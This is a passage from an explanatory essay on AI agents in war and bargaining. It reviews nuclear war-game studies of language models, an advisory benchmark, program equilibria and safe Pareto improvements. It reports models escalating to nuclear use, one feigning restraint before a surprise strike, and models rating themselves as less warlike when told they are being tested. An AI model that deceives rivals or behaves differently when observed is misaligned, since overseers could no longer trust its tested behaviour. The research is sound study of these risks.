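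AI agents might be able to remove much of the private information by giving each other copies of themselves to inspect. If full disclosure would expose a military secret, the copies could inspect each other in isolation and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Agents might also solve the commitment problem by building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty, as in the mergers Dai describes. Indivisible prizes would then be less of a problem too, because the two sides could allocate them by lottery, which works only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

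But an AI might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can inspect a rival or redesign itself, and a state that pauses to build a more transparent agent may fall behind. Present systems might also make the information problem worse. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the same theory to a conflict between AI and people, points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two states that rely on AI weapons could misjudge each other for the same reasons.

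Being better able to make binding commitments can also cause wars, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of what they are bargaining over. Clifton warns that even a modest improvement in credibility could increase the total damage, because agents may make more threats and carry them out. Conditional commitments could help, such as a promise to try a second bargaining procedure if the first demands clash.

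Training could also make agents more willing to fight. If a developer rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for how well they do themselves, they have a reason to accept losses as long as the opponent loses more. Such agents are in effect spiteful, because a rival's losses partly make up for their own, and they prefer war to some peaceful deals they would otherwise accept.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

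Early experiments with language models, all of them on models that are now old, were discouraging. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts.

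Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer test with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Every pair of different models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move of its own and then secretly chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at that point won.

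Wins in the table exclude games that a model played against itself. The last three columns show the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given level.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Nuclear threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
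| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models chose was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models behaved differently. Claude usually did what it announced while the stakes were low, but once it reached mid-level nuclear actions, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It lost all of these games against the other models, and when two copies of it played each other, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it reached at least the level of a tactical strike in every game. In one of these, it spent 18 turns building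 a reputation for restraint and then launched a nuclear campaign on the next turn.

Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines. But the rules alone don't easily explain the differences between models that played under the same rules.

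### How much the rules explain

The absence of concessions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a side that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return. In each turn, territory moved towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. The models could make public statements but could not sign a treaty dividing the disputed territory.

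The rules also left out most of the damage from war. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but only territory counted towards victory. If war does no damage in the example with a prize of 100, each state expects 50 from fighting, and the only deal both would accept is an even split. One scenario ruled out even that split by telling the models that the winner would take everything. Another told them that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne's games therefore show how these models compete when the bargain at the centre of Fearon's puzzle is missing, but not whether they would have found it had it been available.

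*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticises another rule. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of causing an accident, which always replaced the action with one up to three steps higher. The 21 games had 46 accidents. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident turned a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The 14% in the table therefore results from the accident rule.

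Payne's headline result is tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but that count includes every action above that level on the escalation ladder, and some of those actions are threats. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the university's own account of the study, describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered it.

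### Whether a model would give leaders the same advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system is more likely to influence a leader by drafting assessments and options than by choosing a move. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this advisory role. Eight models were asked to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real states as the main actors. They gave about 380,000 answers.

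In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended a strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation in 58%, more than any other model.

These rates conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games that long would include at least one. A small tendency in each piece of advice can therefore matter a great deal if a government keeps asking for advice throughout a crisis.

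The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising and the order of the options. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though the situations were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate. But when they asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. According to their summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

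Models also change their answers when they are told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and the ratings of all 20 models dropped. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on the ratings of 12 models with it.

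A model may look more peaceful in an obvious safety test than it would be as an adviser, and more warlike in a war game that rewards aggression. None of these studies compares a model's simulated choices with advice it gave to a real government, but together they give good reason to distrust any single figure for how warlike a model is. A government that wanted to know how its own system would behave would have to test it with the briefings and instructions its staff really use, and run each test many times.

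### Programs that read each other's code

Owners who delegate a dispute to agents can also change how the agents bargain. Suppose each of the two states has an agent that can demand 60 of the 100 or accept 40. The states split the prize equally if both agents accept, and go to war if both demand.

| | Second agent accepts | Second agent demands |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
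| First agent demands | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Each agent prefers to demand if the other will accept, but would rather accept than fight. In one equilibrium, each agent demands with probability one half, so war breaks out a quarter of the time and each state averages 45.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Here, both states could submit a program that accepts if the other program is an exact copy of itself and demands otherwise. Two such programs split the prize, 50 each. A state that submitted any other program would face a demand and get at most 40. Neither state gains by switching, so the agents keep the peace without a court or a treaty. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

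Testing whether the rival's program is an exact copy requires each state to see the other's real code and to know that the other will run only that code. The code also has to reveal how the agent will behave, and nobody can yet work out a language model's behaviour from its billions of numerical weights. The test is also fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both agents demand and start a war. A better program would check what its rival does, but that is harder.

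Programs that read each other's code can enforce a deal, but their owners have to agree on the deal first, because each state still chooses which program to submit. A program that always demands is in equilibrium with one that always accepts, and the first state would prefer that pair because it would get 60. If both states submit the program that always demands, they fight even though each can read the other's code.

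### Making a failed bargain cost less

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests settling clashing demands with a coin toss. This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed. In this game, the states would instruct their agents to toss a coin for the whole prize whenever both demand 60. Each state would then get an average of 50 from a clash instead of 30.

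The instruction must also tell the agents to keep bargaining as if a clash were still worth 30. If they treated it as worth 50, each would do better by making a demand no matter what the other did, and every dispute would end in a coin toss. A state whose rival would otherwise have given in would average 50 instead of 60, so it would refuse the arrangement. With both parts of the instruction, the agents make the same choices as before, three of the four outcomes stay the same, and the fourth improves for both states.

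Therefore, neither state has to predict how the agents will bargain. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this with choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5, where the better option depends on how they would play.

The first of the remedy's three requirements is that agents bargain the same way after the change. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels, as long as no option is always worse than another. This is doubtful for current language models because they are sensitive to framing. For example, an agent that tries hard to avoid a war may not try as hard to avoid a coin toss, even if its instructions tell it to.

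The owners must also be able to check each other's instructions. Suppose the second state's agent demands half of the time, as in the equilibrium above. If the first state secretly tells its agent what a clash is really worth, the agent will always demand. The first state then averages 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55, compared with 50 if both states follow the arrangement. The second state gets only 45, no more than it averaged when clashes led to war. The same paper explores commitments that others can verify afterwards, but between states these help only if a state that cheats still has something to lose when it is caught.

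Lastly, the loser of the coin toss has to accept the result. This is the commitment problem again, because the loser gets nothing, while war would still be worth 30 to it. If the prize is divisible, the states could split it evenly instead, and neither would have a reason to fight.

Owners can combine the two remedies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first predict the outcome of their usual strategies. If that outcome would be bad for both sides, the programs switch to one that both sides prefer. The programs still need to be able to read each other's code.

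In a related proposal, called a surrogate goal, an owner has its agent treat a threat to do something harmless, such as running a computer simulation of clouds, as seriously as a threat to attack a city. A rival can then get the same concessions by threatening to run the simulation, and if bargaining fails and the rival carries out its threat, nobody dies. This works only if the rival believes that the agent would concede as much to prevent the simulation as to prevent an attack.
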